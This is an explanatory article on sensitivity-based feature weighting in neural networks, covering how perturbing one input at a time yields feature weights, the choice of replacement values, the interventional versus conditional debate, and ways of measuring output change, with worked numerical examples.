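# Sensitivity-based feature weighting in neural networks: perturbing one feature at a time and scoring the change in output

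## What a sensitivity weight is and where the method comes from

Sensitivity-based feature weighting estimates how much each input to a neural network affects its output. The analyst runs the network on a case, changes one input, runs it again and records how much the output changed. The larger the change, the larger that input's weight, which is near zero if the output barely changed. The analyst doesn't need to look inside the network, so the same method works for a price model with a dozen inputs and a language model that reads whole documents.

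A network can be treated as a function $f$ that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns an output $f(x)$. A feature is an input, or part of an input, that the analyst can alter on its own, such as the income on a loan application, a word in a sentence, or a fact stated in a question. Sometimes the output is a single number, such as a price. A network that chooses among several answers computes a raw score, called a logit, for each answer. It converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse" become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The output distribution is the set of probabilities for all possible answers.

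Researchers also use the word "weight" for parts of the network itself. A connection weight is a number, learned in training, that multiplies the signal passing from one node to another. Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, also have attention weights, which set how much each position in a text draws on every other position. The network computes new ones for each text. The analyst, by contrast, calculates a sensitivity weight from outside the network, by comparing its outputs. A feature can have large connection weights, or receive a lot of attention, and still have a sensitivity weight near zero, because later layers may cancel or discard what it contributed.

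### The calculation

A perturbation is a deliberate change to one feature while all the others stay as they were, and the replacement value is whatever goes in that feature's place. In the basic method the replacement value is zero, though the feature's average or values drawn from data are common alternatives. To get the weight of feature $j$:

1. Run the trained network on a case $x_i$ and keep the output.
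2. Put zero in place of feature $j$ and touch nothing else, including the connection weights.
3. Run the network on the altered case.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two outputs.
5. Do the same for all $n$ cases and average the differences.

In symbols, with $x_i^{(j=0)}$ for case $i$ with feature $j$ at zero:

$$w_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|f(x_i)-f\big(x_i^{(j=0)}\big)\right|$$

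Suppose a network predicts house prices, in thousands of euros, and we want the weights of two features, size and garden, over three houses.

| House | Normal prediction | Size at zero | Change | Garden at zero | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 180 | 120 | 290 | 10 |
| B | 200 | 120 | 80 | 205 | 5 |
| C | 250 | 160 | 90 | 240 | 10 |

The weight of size is (120 + 80 + 90) / 3 = 96.7, and the weight of garden is (10 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 8.3. Dividing each by their total, so that the weights sum to one, gives 92% for size and 8% for garden. These percentages are shares of the total change, not of any house's price. For example, setting size to zero lowered house A's predicted price by 40%, not 92%.

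House B's price rose without its garden, but taking the absolute value hides this. If we kept the signs, the average for garden would drop from 8.3 to 5. A feature that raised half the prices and lowered the other half by the same amount would average zero, even though it mattered for every house. Taking the absolute value prevents this cancellation, but the resulting weight doesn't show whether gardens raise or lower prices.

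Each case needs one normal run and one run per feature, so $n$ cases with $d$ features need $n(d+1)$ runs. The houses example needs nine. A thousand cases with a thousand features need about a million runs, which takes little compute for a small network but a lot for a large one.

Setting an input to zero removes its effect on an ordinary network. Each node in the first layer multiplies every input by a connection weight and adds up the results, so an input of zero adds nothing to any of these sums. This is the same as cutting the input's connections, which is why some descriptions of the method refer to "removing" an input node and others to setting it to zero.

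### Weights for finding similar cases

The formula comes from C. K. Shin, S. C. Park and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, who published a series of papers from 1999 onwards. Keane and Kenny (2019) survey this work in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* and give the formula in the plain form above, which they trace to the 1999 paper. The group wanted to explain a network's predictions by showing people similar past cases, more than to rank features, so it needed to know which similarities mattered.

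Shin, Yun and colleagues (2000), in *A Hybrid Approach of Neural Network and Memory Based learning*, describe two technologies with complementary faults. A neural network predicts well, but people cannot read the knowledge stored in it. Memory-based reasoning, also known as case-based reasoning, keeps a store of past cases and answers a new query by looking up the most similar ones. Anyone can follow that, but "similar" needs a definition, and the usual retrieval method (k-nearest neighbours, which fetches the $k$ closest cases) treats every feature as equally important. The group's solution was to train the network first, extract a weight for each feature from it, and use those weights in the lookup. The distance between a stored case $x$ and a query $q$ is then

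$$\text{Distance}(x,q)=\sqrt{\sum_{j} w_j\,\text{diff}(x_j,q_j)^2}$$

where diff is the ordinary numerical gap for numbers. For categories it is 0 if the two values match and 1 if they do not.

In the house example, size and garden are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the lookup compares a query house with two old sales. The first sale differs from the query only in garden, by 0.4, and the second only in size, by 0.2. With equal weights of one, the distances are 0.4 and 0.2, so the lookup returns the second sale. With weights of 0.92 for size and 0.08 for garden, the distances become 0.11 and 0.19, so it returns the first. These weights favour the sale that matches in size because the network has learned that size drives price.

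Keane and Kenny call such a pair a twin-system. The network and the case store use the same data, and the network makes the prediction while the retrieved cases explain it. If the network predicts the price of a house, for example, the user also sees a few past sales of houses that are similar in the features that most affect the prediction. This works only if the network is accurate, the weights match what it computes, and the user knows enough about houses to see the resemblance. Keane and Kenny found 34 papers describing true twin-systems. Of all the papers they read, fewer than five adequately tested whether the cases helped people understand the model, so there is little evidence that they do.

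In 1999, Caruana and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs no feature weights. Working with a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia, they proposed finding similar patients by comparing the activity of the network's hidden nodes (the nodes between input and output). Users cannot interpret the resulting similarity in terms of features such as age or blood pressure, and Keane and Kenny suggest that this lack of transparency may be why few people pursued the method.

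The Korean group began with semiconductor manufacturing. Shin and Park report in *A Machine Learning Approach to Yield Management in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2000) that a typical wafer has more than 1,000 recorded process parameters. A lookup that weighted them all equally would mostly match wafers on irrelevant details.

### Four schemes and how they fared

The group compared four ways of extracting weights from a trained network: sensitivity, activity, saliency and relevance. Biswas, Chakraborty and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid case-based reasoning system by cost-sensitive neural network for classification*, describe all four for a network with one hidden layer and one output. Phetkaew does the same in *A Hybrid Approach of Neural Network and Memory-Based Learning to Data Mining*, a review of the 2000 paper with the same title.

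Both accounts modify the plain formula slightly by dividing the change in each case by the normal prediction before averaging. For the three houses, setting size to zero lowers the price by 40%, 40% and 36%, an average of 38.7%, and setting garden to zero changes it by 3.3%, 2.5% and 4%, an average of 3.3%. After scaling, the weights are again 92% and 8%, because the houses respond so similarly. This relative version keeps expensive cases from dominating. A mansion priced at 2,000 that loses 100 without its garden would add ten times as much as house A to the plain sum for garden, but only 5% to the relative sum, slightly more than house C's 4%. However, the relative version can give too much weight to changes in small predictions. A probability that rises from 0.01 to 0.03 counts as a 200% change, while one that falls from 0.9 to 0.5 counts as 44%. If the normal prediction is zero, the ratio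 is undefined.

The remaining schemes look different on paper but share a skeleton. Write $u_{hj}$ for the connection weight from feature $j$ to hidden node $h$, and $v_h$ for the connection weight from that node to the output. Each scheme then has the form

$$\sum_h u_{hj}^2\, v_h^2\, c_h$$

which adds up the squared strength of every path from the feature to the output. They differ in the factor $c_h$:

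- In saliency, $c_h$ is 1, so only the strength of the paths counts.
- In activity, $c_h$ is the variance of the hidden node's activation over the training data, so a path through a node that hardly ever changes counts for little.
- In relevance, $c_h$ is the variance of the connection weights that enter the node.

Saliency and relevance therefore require no data after training. Activity is calculated from the unaltered training cases, and sensitivity is the only one of these measures that requires running the network on altered cases.

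The 2000 paper reports tests of the schemes on six tasks. Two are artificial: odd parity, where the answer depends on whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and a task built on a sine curve. The other four use real data on breast cancer diagnosis, credit card applications, sonar signals and the fuel consumption of cars. According to Keane and Kenny, sensitivity and activity seemed to do best, which the group explained by saying that these two matched the network's function more closely. This is only a tendency, because the ranking changed from one dataset to another, but it makes sense, since only these two schemes take account of what the network does with actual cases.

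Phetkaew also reports that the combined system's error rate stayed low as the experimenters added irrelevant features. But the system gave no answer when the network and the retrieved cases predicted different classes, or numbers that differed by more than a set margin. The share of unanswered queries rose moderately with the number of irrelevant features. Part of the low error rate may therefore come from skipping hard queries, and the result supports the combined system more than it supports any particular set of weights.

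Later comparisons were less favorable to sensitivity. In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane (2019) tested several weighting methods by whether the retrieved cases matched the network's own predictions. Their new method, COLE, which builds on each feature's contribution to the prediction, performed best. But in their survey they also note that LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model around a single case, was not appreciably better in such tests than weights averaged over all cases, including sensitivity weights.

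Weights from all four schemes also reflect any faults in the network they describe. Biswas and colleagues point out that when one class heavily outnumbers the other in the training data, the network becomes biased towards the common class, and the weights taken from it have the same bias. They added a training parameter that penalises errors on the rare class more heavily, then extracted the weights with the same formulas. In tests on seven datasets, these weights improved case retrieval over those from a standard network. A sensitivity weight describes a particular trained network, so using it to make a claim about houses or patients also requires assuming that the network got them right.

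### Reading weights off the connections

Saliency and relevance belong to a wider family of methods that never alter an input. The survey *Feature Saliency Measures* separates two approaches, one based on changes in a network's output or its probability of error, the other on the size of the connection weights leaving each feature. Zeng and Martinez (2004), in *Feature Weighting Using Neural Networks*, used the second approach, giving large weights to features with strong connections. Their weights improved nearest-neighbour classification on 14 of 15 real-world tasks, and on 9 the improved classifier beat the network itself. This makes the weights useful for prediction but doesn't show that they describe the network, and wherever the classifier beat the network, the two must have made different predictions on some cases. A feature can also have strong connections without affecting the output.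 If a feature feeds two identical hidden nodes with a connection weight of 1 each, and one node feeds the output with weight 1 and the other with weight −1, the two paths cancel exactly. Altering the feature then never changes the output, so its sensitivity weight is 0, although its saliency is 1 + 1 = 2.

### Three choices behind every such method

The Korean measure is one of many methods that remove part of the input and measure how the model's behaviour changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 of these methods and showed that three choices define each one: how it removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results into a score or a selection of features. Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others. The table lists five of the 26 methods.

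| Method | How it removes a feature | What it measures | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets it to zero | The prediction | One feature removed at a time |
| CXPlain | Sets it to zero | The error of the prediction | One feature removed at a time |
| PredDiff | Averages over values that fit the other features | The prediction | One feature removed at a time |
| Permutation test | Averages over values from the data | The error over the whole dataset | One feature removed at a time |
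| SHAP | Averages over values from the data, with or without regard to the other features | The prediction | Shapley value |

The Korean measure is not among the 26, but it fits the scheme. It matches occlusion, a method from image recognition that blanks out part of a picture, on all three choices, and it averages the absolute changes over many cases. CXPlain differs from occlusion only in what it measures. It compares predictions with the correct answer, so a feature that moves the prediction a long way without making it more or less accurate would score high under occlusion and low under CXPlain. Methods also differ in what they count as the prediction, since some use the probability of one answer and others use its logit.

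The last column matters because features can act together. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ possible subsets to keep, and removing one feature at a time tests only $d + 1$ of them: the full set, and each set with a single feature missing. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, uses all $2^d$ subsets. It averages the effect of adding a feature over every order in which the features could be added, so researchers usually have to approximate it.

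As Covert and colleagues point out, most models need a value for every feature before they can predict anything, so an analyst who wants to remove a feature generally has to replace its value with another.

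## What to put in place of the feature

The size of a sensitivity weight depends on what the analyst puts in place of the feature's actual value. Setting a house's garden size to zero shows what the garden adds compared with having none, while setting it to the average shows what it adds compared with a typical garden. The same feature can get a large weight with one replacement and a small weight with the other.

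### Zero and the average

If zero replaces the feature's value, the weight measures how much the output changes when the feature contributes nothing. Zero has a plain meaning for some features, such as garden area, where it means that the house has no garden. But no house has a floor area of zero, and zero degrees is a different temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit.

A linear model makes the problem easy to see. Its output is a constant plus each feature multiplied by a fixed coefficient:

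$$f(x)=b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_dx_d$$

Setting feature $j$ to zero deletes the term $b_jx_{ij}$ and leaves everything else alone, so the output for case $i$ changes by $|b_jx_{ij}|$. Averaging over all $n$ cases gives

$$w_j=|b_j|\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_{ij}|$$

The coefficient is part of the model, but the second factor is the feature's average distance from zero, which depends on the scale's zero point.

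Suppose a model predicts an ice cream stall's daily sales as 50 + 2 × temperature + 0.5 × visitors. On three days the temperature is 10, 20 and 30 °C, and the number of visitors is 200, 150 and 250. Replacing temperature with zero changes the prediction by an average of 2 × 20 = 40, and replacing visitors with zero changes it by an average of 0.5 × 200 = 100, so these are the two weights. If the analyst records temperature in kelvin instead, every temperature value rises by 273.15. The coefficient stays at 2 and the constant falls from 50 to −496.3, so the model's predictions are the same. But the weight of temperature rises to 2 × 293.15 = 586.3, and its share of the total weight rises from 29% to 85%.

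Replacing the feature with its average $\bar{x}_j$ solves this. The change for case $i$ becomes $|b_j|\,|x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j|$, and converting to kelvin shifts the value and the average by the same amount. The weights are 13.3 for temperature and 16.7 for visitors on either scale. Converting to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weights either, because it multiplies the distances from the average by 1.8 and divides the coefficient by 1.8.

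Many networks take standardised inputs, made by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Replacing a feature with zero is then the same as replacing it with its average. If the inputs run from 0 to 1 instead, zero usually stands for the lowest value in the data. Anyone interpreting a published weight therefore needs to know how the analyst scaled the inputs.

Using the average also has problems. For a house of average size, size gets a weight of zero, however strongly the price depends on it. A yes-or-no feature, such as whether a house has a garage, might average 0.6, a value that no house has, so the network was never trained on it. The average also depends on which cases are included. A typical July temperature is close to the average for July but high compared with the average for the whole year.

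A network can learn to treat zero as "missing" if it is trained on cases with some features set to zero, as in INVASE, a method included in the survey by Covert and colleagues. An analyst who receives an already trained network can't use this approach.

### A fixed step and its limit, the derivative

The analyst can shift the feature's value by a set amount, rather than erase it, and measure how much the output changes. The shift is usually a percentage of the value or one standard deviation.

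A percentage step brings back the zero-point problem. Raising a feature by 10% in a linear model changes the output by $0.1\,|b_jx_{ij}|$, a tenth of the change from setting it to zero. A 10% step from 20 °C is 2 degrees, or 29 degrees if the same temperature is recorded in kelvin. A step of one standard deviation $s_j$ changes the output by $|b_j|s_j$, which doesn't depend on the zero point. The table compares the replacements in the ice cream stall example.

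| Replacement | Weight of temperature | Weight of visitors | Temperature's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, in Celsius | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| Zero, in kelvin | 586.3 | 100 | 85% |
| Average, either scale | 13.3 | 16.7 | 44% |
| One standard deviation up, either scale | 20 | 25 | 44% |

In a nonlinear network, a step up and a step down can have different effects, so it makes sense to try both. A step can also push the most extreme cases outside the range of the data, and it means little for a yes-or-no feature.

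*NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) describes two older variants. One adds random noise to an input while holding the others constant, and records how much the network's error changes. The other, the profile method, moves one input across its whole range while holding the others at fixed levels, such as their medians, and plots the predictions. The plot shows the shape of the response as well as its size, but some of the input combinations may never occur in practice.

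If the analyst keeps shrinking the step and divides the change in output by the step each time, the result settles on the partial derivative, the slope of the output with respect to that one feature:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x_i)=\lim_{h\to 0}\frac{f(x_i+he_j)-f(x_i)}{h}$$

Here $x_i+he_j$ is case $i$ with $h$ added to feature $j$, and the score is the change in output divided by $h$. For the function $x^2$ at $x=3$, a step of 1 gives (16 − 9) / 1 = 7, a step of 0.1 gives 0.61 / 0.1 = 6.1, and a step of 0.01 gives 6.01. These values approach the derivative, 6. In a linear model, a step of any size gives the coefficient $b_j$.

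Software such as NeuralSens calculates the derivative with the chain rule, multiplying connection weights by the slopes of the activation functions, layer by layer, without running the network on altered inputs. It does this at real cases, which avoids artificial combinations of inputs. But a derivative is a change per unit, so a length in metres gets a derivative a thousand times as large as the same length in millimetres. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore advise normalising the inputs first.

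They also claim, too strongly, that any two networks that predict precisely enough will have the same derivatives, regardless of structure and training. Adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its values by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10. A ripple too small to affect accuracy can therefore dominate a derivative, but it would barely affect the change in output over a step much longer than its period.

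Derivatives have also been used to weight features. In 2019, researchers compared derivative-based weights with the leading weighting methods of the time on public benchmark datasets, face images and datasets they had built themselves, noting that direct comparisons had been lacking. They reported that the derivative weights performed better under a range of conditions and could handle numerical outputs without first sorting them into classes. This result supports using the weights as a tool, but it doesn't show whether a derivative describes a network better than a larger step does. On a steep threshold, the two give completely different results.

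Suppose a network approves loans when income exceeds about 30,000 euros. For an income of $x$ thousand euros, the probability of approval is $1/(1+e^{-(x-30)})$. An applicant who earns 40,000 has a probability of 0.99995, and the derivative there is 0.00005 per thousand euros, so income looks irrelevant. If we replace the applicant's income with an average of 25,000, the probability drops to 0.007. This large step shows that the approval depended on income, although the derivative is correct in indicating that a small raise or pay cut would make no difference. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, make the same point about whole datasets, that if no case lies near the threshold, the derivatives are low everywhere even though the predictions range widely.

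### A value from another case

Shuffling replaces a feature's values with others from the same dataset. The analyst shuffles one column, so that each house gets another house's garden, and runs the network again. The weight then measures how much the output changes when the feature takes a different value from the data. Because every replacement is a value that occurs in the data, the method also works for categories. The shuffle is random, so analysts usually repeat it several times and average the results.

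The best-known version of shuffling, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much the error grows, not how much the output changes. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that if the network predicts perfectly and the error is squared, the growth in error equals the average squared change in output. Findings about error after shuffling therefore carry over fairly well to sensitivity weights when the network is accurate. In a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected growth in error is $2b_j^2$ times the sum of the feature's squared distances from its average, so shuffling also avoids the zero-point problem.

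Shuffling one feature ignores the others. Suppose a network predicts a safe dose of medicine from age, height and weight, and one case is a four-year-old who is 102 cm tall and weighs 16 kg. Shuffling height might give this child an adult's height of 185 cm while leaving age and weight unchanged. No such person exists, so the training data included nobody like that. The network still returns a dose, but nothing in its training made that dose likely to be right, and the score for height is partly based on it. Borgonovo and colleagues give the examples of retired children and people who finished school before they were born, and Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men. Replacing height with zero or the average causes the same problem, since the child would then be 0 cm or perhaps 165 cm tall.

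Hooker and Mentch measured the damage on data simulated from a known formula. The outcome was a sum of ten features, with coefficients of 1 for the first five and 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for the rest, plus a little noise. They trained neural networks with 20 hidden nodes, random forests and linear models on 2,000 cases, then ranked the features by shuffling. When all features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the networks and forests ranked them above the other three features with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the features correctly.

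This happens because shuffling makes the network extrapolate, or predict far from any training case. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, the data contain almost no cases where one is high and the other low, but shuffling one of them creates many. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on such data and found that their predictions differed much more in the empty regions than near the data. These erratic predictions inflate the measured change. A linear model doesn't have this problem because it follows the same straight line everywhere.

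Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the simulation and found a smaller error for networks. Shuffling overstated the weights of the two correlated features in the random forest, but in the network those weights stayed close to their values without the correlation. Networks with correlated inputs are therefore at risk of this error, but its size varies with the training.

Real data can produce extreme results. On the Boston housing data (506 records with 13 features), Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with added terms for pairs of features. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the house prices is 84, so the model did far worse with the shuffled feature than guessing the average price for every house would. For one house with a predicted price of 6, SHAP, which also combines values from different cases, gave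 the property tax rate a contribution of 448. Some of the predictions used to calculate that figure were around −1000. The results for the neural network were less extreme. Shuffling gave road access about four times the weight it had under a restricted method, but the most important features stayed the same.

### A value that fits the other features

The obvious remedy is to draw the replacement from values that are plausible given the case's other features. Our four-year-old would then get a height of 98 or 106 cm, and the input would resemble the network's training data. Formally, the replacement comes from the conditional distribution $p(x_j\mid x_{-j})$, where $x_{-j}$ stands for all features except $j$.

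Somebody has to estimate this distribution, and with many features that is hard. Borgonovo and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Convert each feature to a normal score, based on its rank in the data.
2. Predict the feature's score from the scores of all the other features.
3. Take the leftover, the part that the prediction missed, and shuffle these leftovers between cases.
4. Add each shuffled leftover to the prediction and convert the result back to the original units.

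A child's new height is then the height expected for that age and weight, plus another child's deviation from their own expected height. The conversion in the first and last steps keeps every new value within the range of the data. The altered cases provably follow the same distribution as the originals, provided that the features, once converted to the score scale, depend on each other as normal variables do.

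On the Boston data, the procedure cut the weight of the zoning feature from about 220 to 0.72. A second method, which generates artificial copies of the features called knockoffs, gave a weight of 54. Both methods aim for realistic values, but their results differ by a factor of 75 because the weight depends a lot on how each method models the data.

Using fitted values also changes the weight into a measure of the information a feature adds to the other features. If a dataset holds height in both centimetres and inches, each column determines the other exactly. The fitted replacement equals the original value, so both columns get a weight of zero, even if the network relies on height more than on anything else. In the ten-feature simulation, the true weight of the two correlated features falls from about 0.17 to 0.03 when the replacements fit the other features, although their coefficients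 don't change.

Borgonovo and colleagues treat 0.03 as the ground truth and 0.17 as an error. That is right for someone who wants to know what each feature adds. But the formula multiplies each of the first five features by 1, so equal weights better describe how it responds to them.

### Retraining without the feature

The analyst can also delete the feature's column, train a new network on the remaining features, and compare the two networks. This avoids replacement values and shows how much worse the predictions would be if nobody collected the feature. A hospital might well want to know that before paying for a test, or a bank before paying for a credit report.

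A variant shuffles the feature before training. The shuffled column gives the new network no useful information, but the network keeps the same number of inputs, which makes the comparison fairer. Hooker and Mentch tried both variants alongside fitted values on their ten-feature simulation, and all of them gave the same feature ranking, apart from random variation. They explain this agreement for linear models by proving that each measure depends on $b_j^2$ multiplied by the part of the feature's variation that the other features cannot predict.

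Choosing between shuffling and retraining can change how features rank on real data. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important after shuffling but quite unimportant after retraining, presumably because features such as season carry much of the same information. Both results are consistent with a model that uses temperature for a task that doesn't require it.

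The main objection to retraining as a sensitivity method, noted by Covert and colleagues, is that the predictions without the feature come from a different model, so the comparison cannot isolate what the original network does. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since a thousand features require a thousand extra networks, and two training runs can differ by chance even on identical data. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) state in the subtitle of *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, the published version of the 2019 paper, that variable importance "requires at least one more model". Retraining adds another network, while using fitted values adds a model of the data.

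### The dispute over unrealistic inputs

Researchers disagree about whether an analyst should test a network on inputs that could never occur. Most of the debate concerns Shapley values, which involve removing several features at once, but it applies to any method that replaces values. Some researchers draw replacements without regard to the other features, as shuffling does, and call the result interventional. Others draw values that are plausible given the other features, and call the result conditional or observational.

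Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional side. They argue that the conditional approach treats setting a value as if it were observing one, a distinction from Judea Pearl's work on causality. If we observe that a person is 185 cm tall, we expect that person to weigh more. If we type 185 into the height field of a program, the weight field does not change. A network is like this program in that its inputs can take any combination of values, so we find out how it uses height by setting height and leaving the other inputs unchanged.

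The conditional approach can also credit a feature that the model never uses. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some credit, because it helps to guess waist circumference when that is among the missing features. Interventional Shapley values gave it none. The unearned credit is a side effect of removing several features together, and it can't arise when the analyst alters one feature at a time, since changing an unused input never changes the output. Chen and colleagues suggest that this side effect may be useful for revealing that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its designers left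 out.

One argument for using only realistic inputs is that a network's output for an adult-sized toddler never affects anyone, and nothing in training constrained it. Feature weights that depend on such outputs reflect arbitrary extrapolation, as with the house whose price went to −1000. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland favor realistic inputs for applications in risk management. Covert and colleagues add that if we treat the output as a prediction and then lose one feature, the rules of probability require us to average the output over the values that feature could have, given the other features.

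Chen and colleagues argue that the right replacement depends on the purpose, and offer one experiment for each side. In the first, they trained a loan model and imagined applicants trying to lower their predicted risk of default. They ranked each applicant's features, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was nearly guaranteed, because the loan model is linear on the scale they measured, and for a linear model the interventional Shapley value of a feature is $b_j(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$, the amount by which the output changes when the feature moves to its average.

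The second experiment used gene activity in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise, and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because it spread credit across each group. A linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes did about as well with interventional values. It took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Someone interested mainly in the data may therefore do better to change the model than the replacement value.

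Researchers still haven't settled on what to put in place of the feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, recommends interventional values for debugging and for finding out how a model works, and conditional values for measuring predictive importance in the data as they are. It also lists a compromise that computes the interventional quantity but uses only realistic combinations of feature values. If the features are independent, every combination of ordinary values is realistic, and the interventional and conditional approaches agree.

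A sensitivity weight is meant to describe a particular network, so the argument for setting the feature directly is stronger, as long as the network's outputs on the altered inputs make sense. An analyst can check this by plotting the predictions before and after the perturbation, as Borgonovo and colleagues do, and looking for impossible values such as negative house prices. Comparing shuffled weights with fitted ones is a poorer check, because a gap between them can come from wild extrapolation, which inflates the shuffled weight, or from redundancy, which lowers the fitted one. The linear model in the simulation doesn't extrapolate wildly, yet its shuffled and fitted weights for the two correlated features still differ by a factor of five.

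### Changing the connections instead of the value

Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou (2026), in *From Weight Perturbation to Feature Attribution for Explaining Fully Connected Neural Networks*, propose leaving the input alone. They want to avoid unrealistic inputs and a related problem called added bias, where the replacement brings in information of its own, as when a black square over part of a photograph creates new edges. Their method, XWP, takes the connection weights that lead from one feature into the first layer and resets them to the values they had before training. All other connection weights keep their trained values. The score is the difference between the two outputs:

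$$R_j(x)=f(x)-f_{W_j=W_j^0}(x)$$

where $W_j$ is the set of connection weights attached to feature $j$ and $W_j^0$ is the same set before training. The sign flips for answers other than the one under study. A companion method, XWPc, does the reverse. It resets the connections of every other feature and keeps the trained ones only for feature $j$, to see what that feature achieves alone.

They tested both on networks that classify small greyscale images and compared them with five established methods. One dataset has 29,900 printed digits in different fonts, and the other has 70,000 pictures of clothing. The first measure, average drop, is the loss of confidence after masking the 20% of pixels that a method ranks highest, so higher is better. The second, the deletion score, is the area under the confidence curve as pixels are removed in order of rank, so lower is better. The table includes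 integrated gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Method | Digits: average drop | Digits: deletion score | Clothing: average drop | Clothing: deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.327 | 0.126 | 0.636 | 0.489 |
| Shapley values | 0.357 | 0.095 | 0.633 | 0.491 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.350 | 0.157 | 0.661 | 0.461 |
| XWP | 0.308 | 0.138 | 0.647 | 0.473 |
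| XWPc | 0.352 | 0.162 | 0.655 | 0.524 |

Neither of the new methods, XWP and XWPc, came first on any measure, though XWPc came second on average drop for both datasets. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou conclude that their methods are more stable than competing methods and outperform occlusion. The results only partly support the second claim, since each method beat occlusion in two of the four columns.

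The results are probably so close because the two methods often change the sums at the hidden nodes by similar amounts. Setting feature $j$ to zero subtracts $x_ju_{hj}$ from the sum at hidden node $h$, where $u_{hj}$ is the connection weight. Resetting the connection subtracts $x_j(u_{hj}-u_{hj}^0)$, where $u_{hj}^0$ is the connection weight before training, usually a small random number. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou observe that many of XWP's images strongly resemble those from occlusion. Both amounts are also proportional to $x_j$. A black pixel with a value of zero therefore gets an XWP score of zero, and switching a temperature from Celsius to kelvin would change its XWP score, just as it would change a feature weight computed by setting the temperature to zero.

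XWP keeps the input realistic, but it runs it through a network that is part trained and part untrained, and nobody trained this mixture to give sensible answers. It also requires a copy of the network from before training, which outside analysts rarely have. The paper is still under review, and it acknowledges that the choice of replacement value matters less for such simple images. It leaves tests on more complex data and on transformers to future work.

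## How to measure the change in output

After replacing a feature's value and running the network again, the analyst has two outputs to compare. For a single number, such as a house price, the absolute difference is enough. But when a network chooses among several answers, perturbing one feature can change all their probabilities at once, so the analyst needs a distance measure, a rule for expressing how much two output distributions differ as one number. Different distance measures can rank the same features in opposite orders.

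Suppose a network takes a patient's symptoms as input and outputs a probability for each of three diagnoses. One patient has neither a fever nor a stiff neck. Perturbing feature A changes "no fever" to "fever", and perturbing feature B changes "no stiff neck" to "stiff neck".

| Output | Cold | Flu | Meningitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Feature A perturbed | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
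| Feature B perturbed | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Perturbing feature A moves 0.15 of the probability from cold to flu, which makes flu the most likely diagnosis. Perturbing feature B moves only 0.09, and cold remains the most likely, but a rare and dangerous diagnosis becomes ten times as likely. One could reasonably give either feature the larger weight.

### Following one answer

The simplest measure scores 1 if the perturbation changes the network's most likely answer and 0 if it doesn't, so A scores 1 and B scores 0. The average score over many cases is the share of answers that flip. This measure works even when a system returns its answer without probabilities. However, it misses changes in probability that don't flip the answer. If the probability of cold fell from 0.60 to 0.50 and that of flu rose to 0.49, the score would be 0, but shifting another 0.01 from cold to flu would raise it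 to 1.

The analyst can instead pick one answer $k$ and measure the change in its probability, $|p_k-q_k|$, where $p$ is the base distribution and $q$ the new one. The score ranges from 0 to 1. For cold, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0, and for meningitis, A scores 0 and B scores 0.09. An analyst who tracks only the most likely diagnosis would therefore conclude that a stiff neck makes no difference.

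Taking logarithms first gives $|\ln p_k-\ln q_k|$, which depends on the ratio of the two probabilities and has no upper limit. The rise in the probability of meningitis from 0.01 to 0.10 scores 2.30, while the rise for flu from 0.39 to 0.54 scores 0.33.

A third option is the answer's logit. A single logit is hard to interpret, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 5 and 3, for example, give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0. The difference between two logits doesn't have this problem, since it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

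$$z_a-z_b=\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

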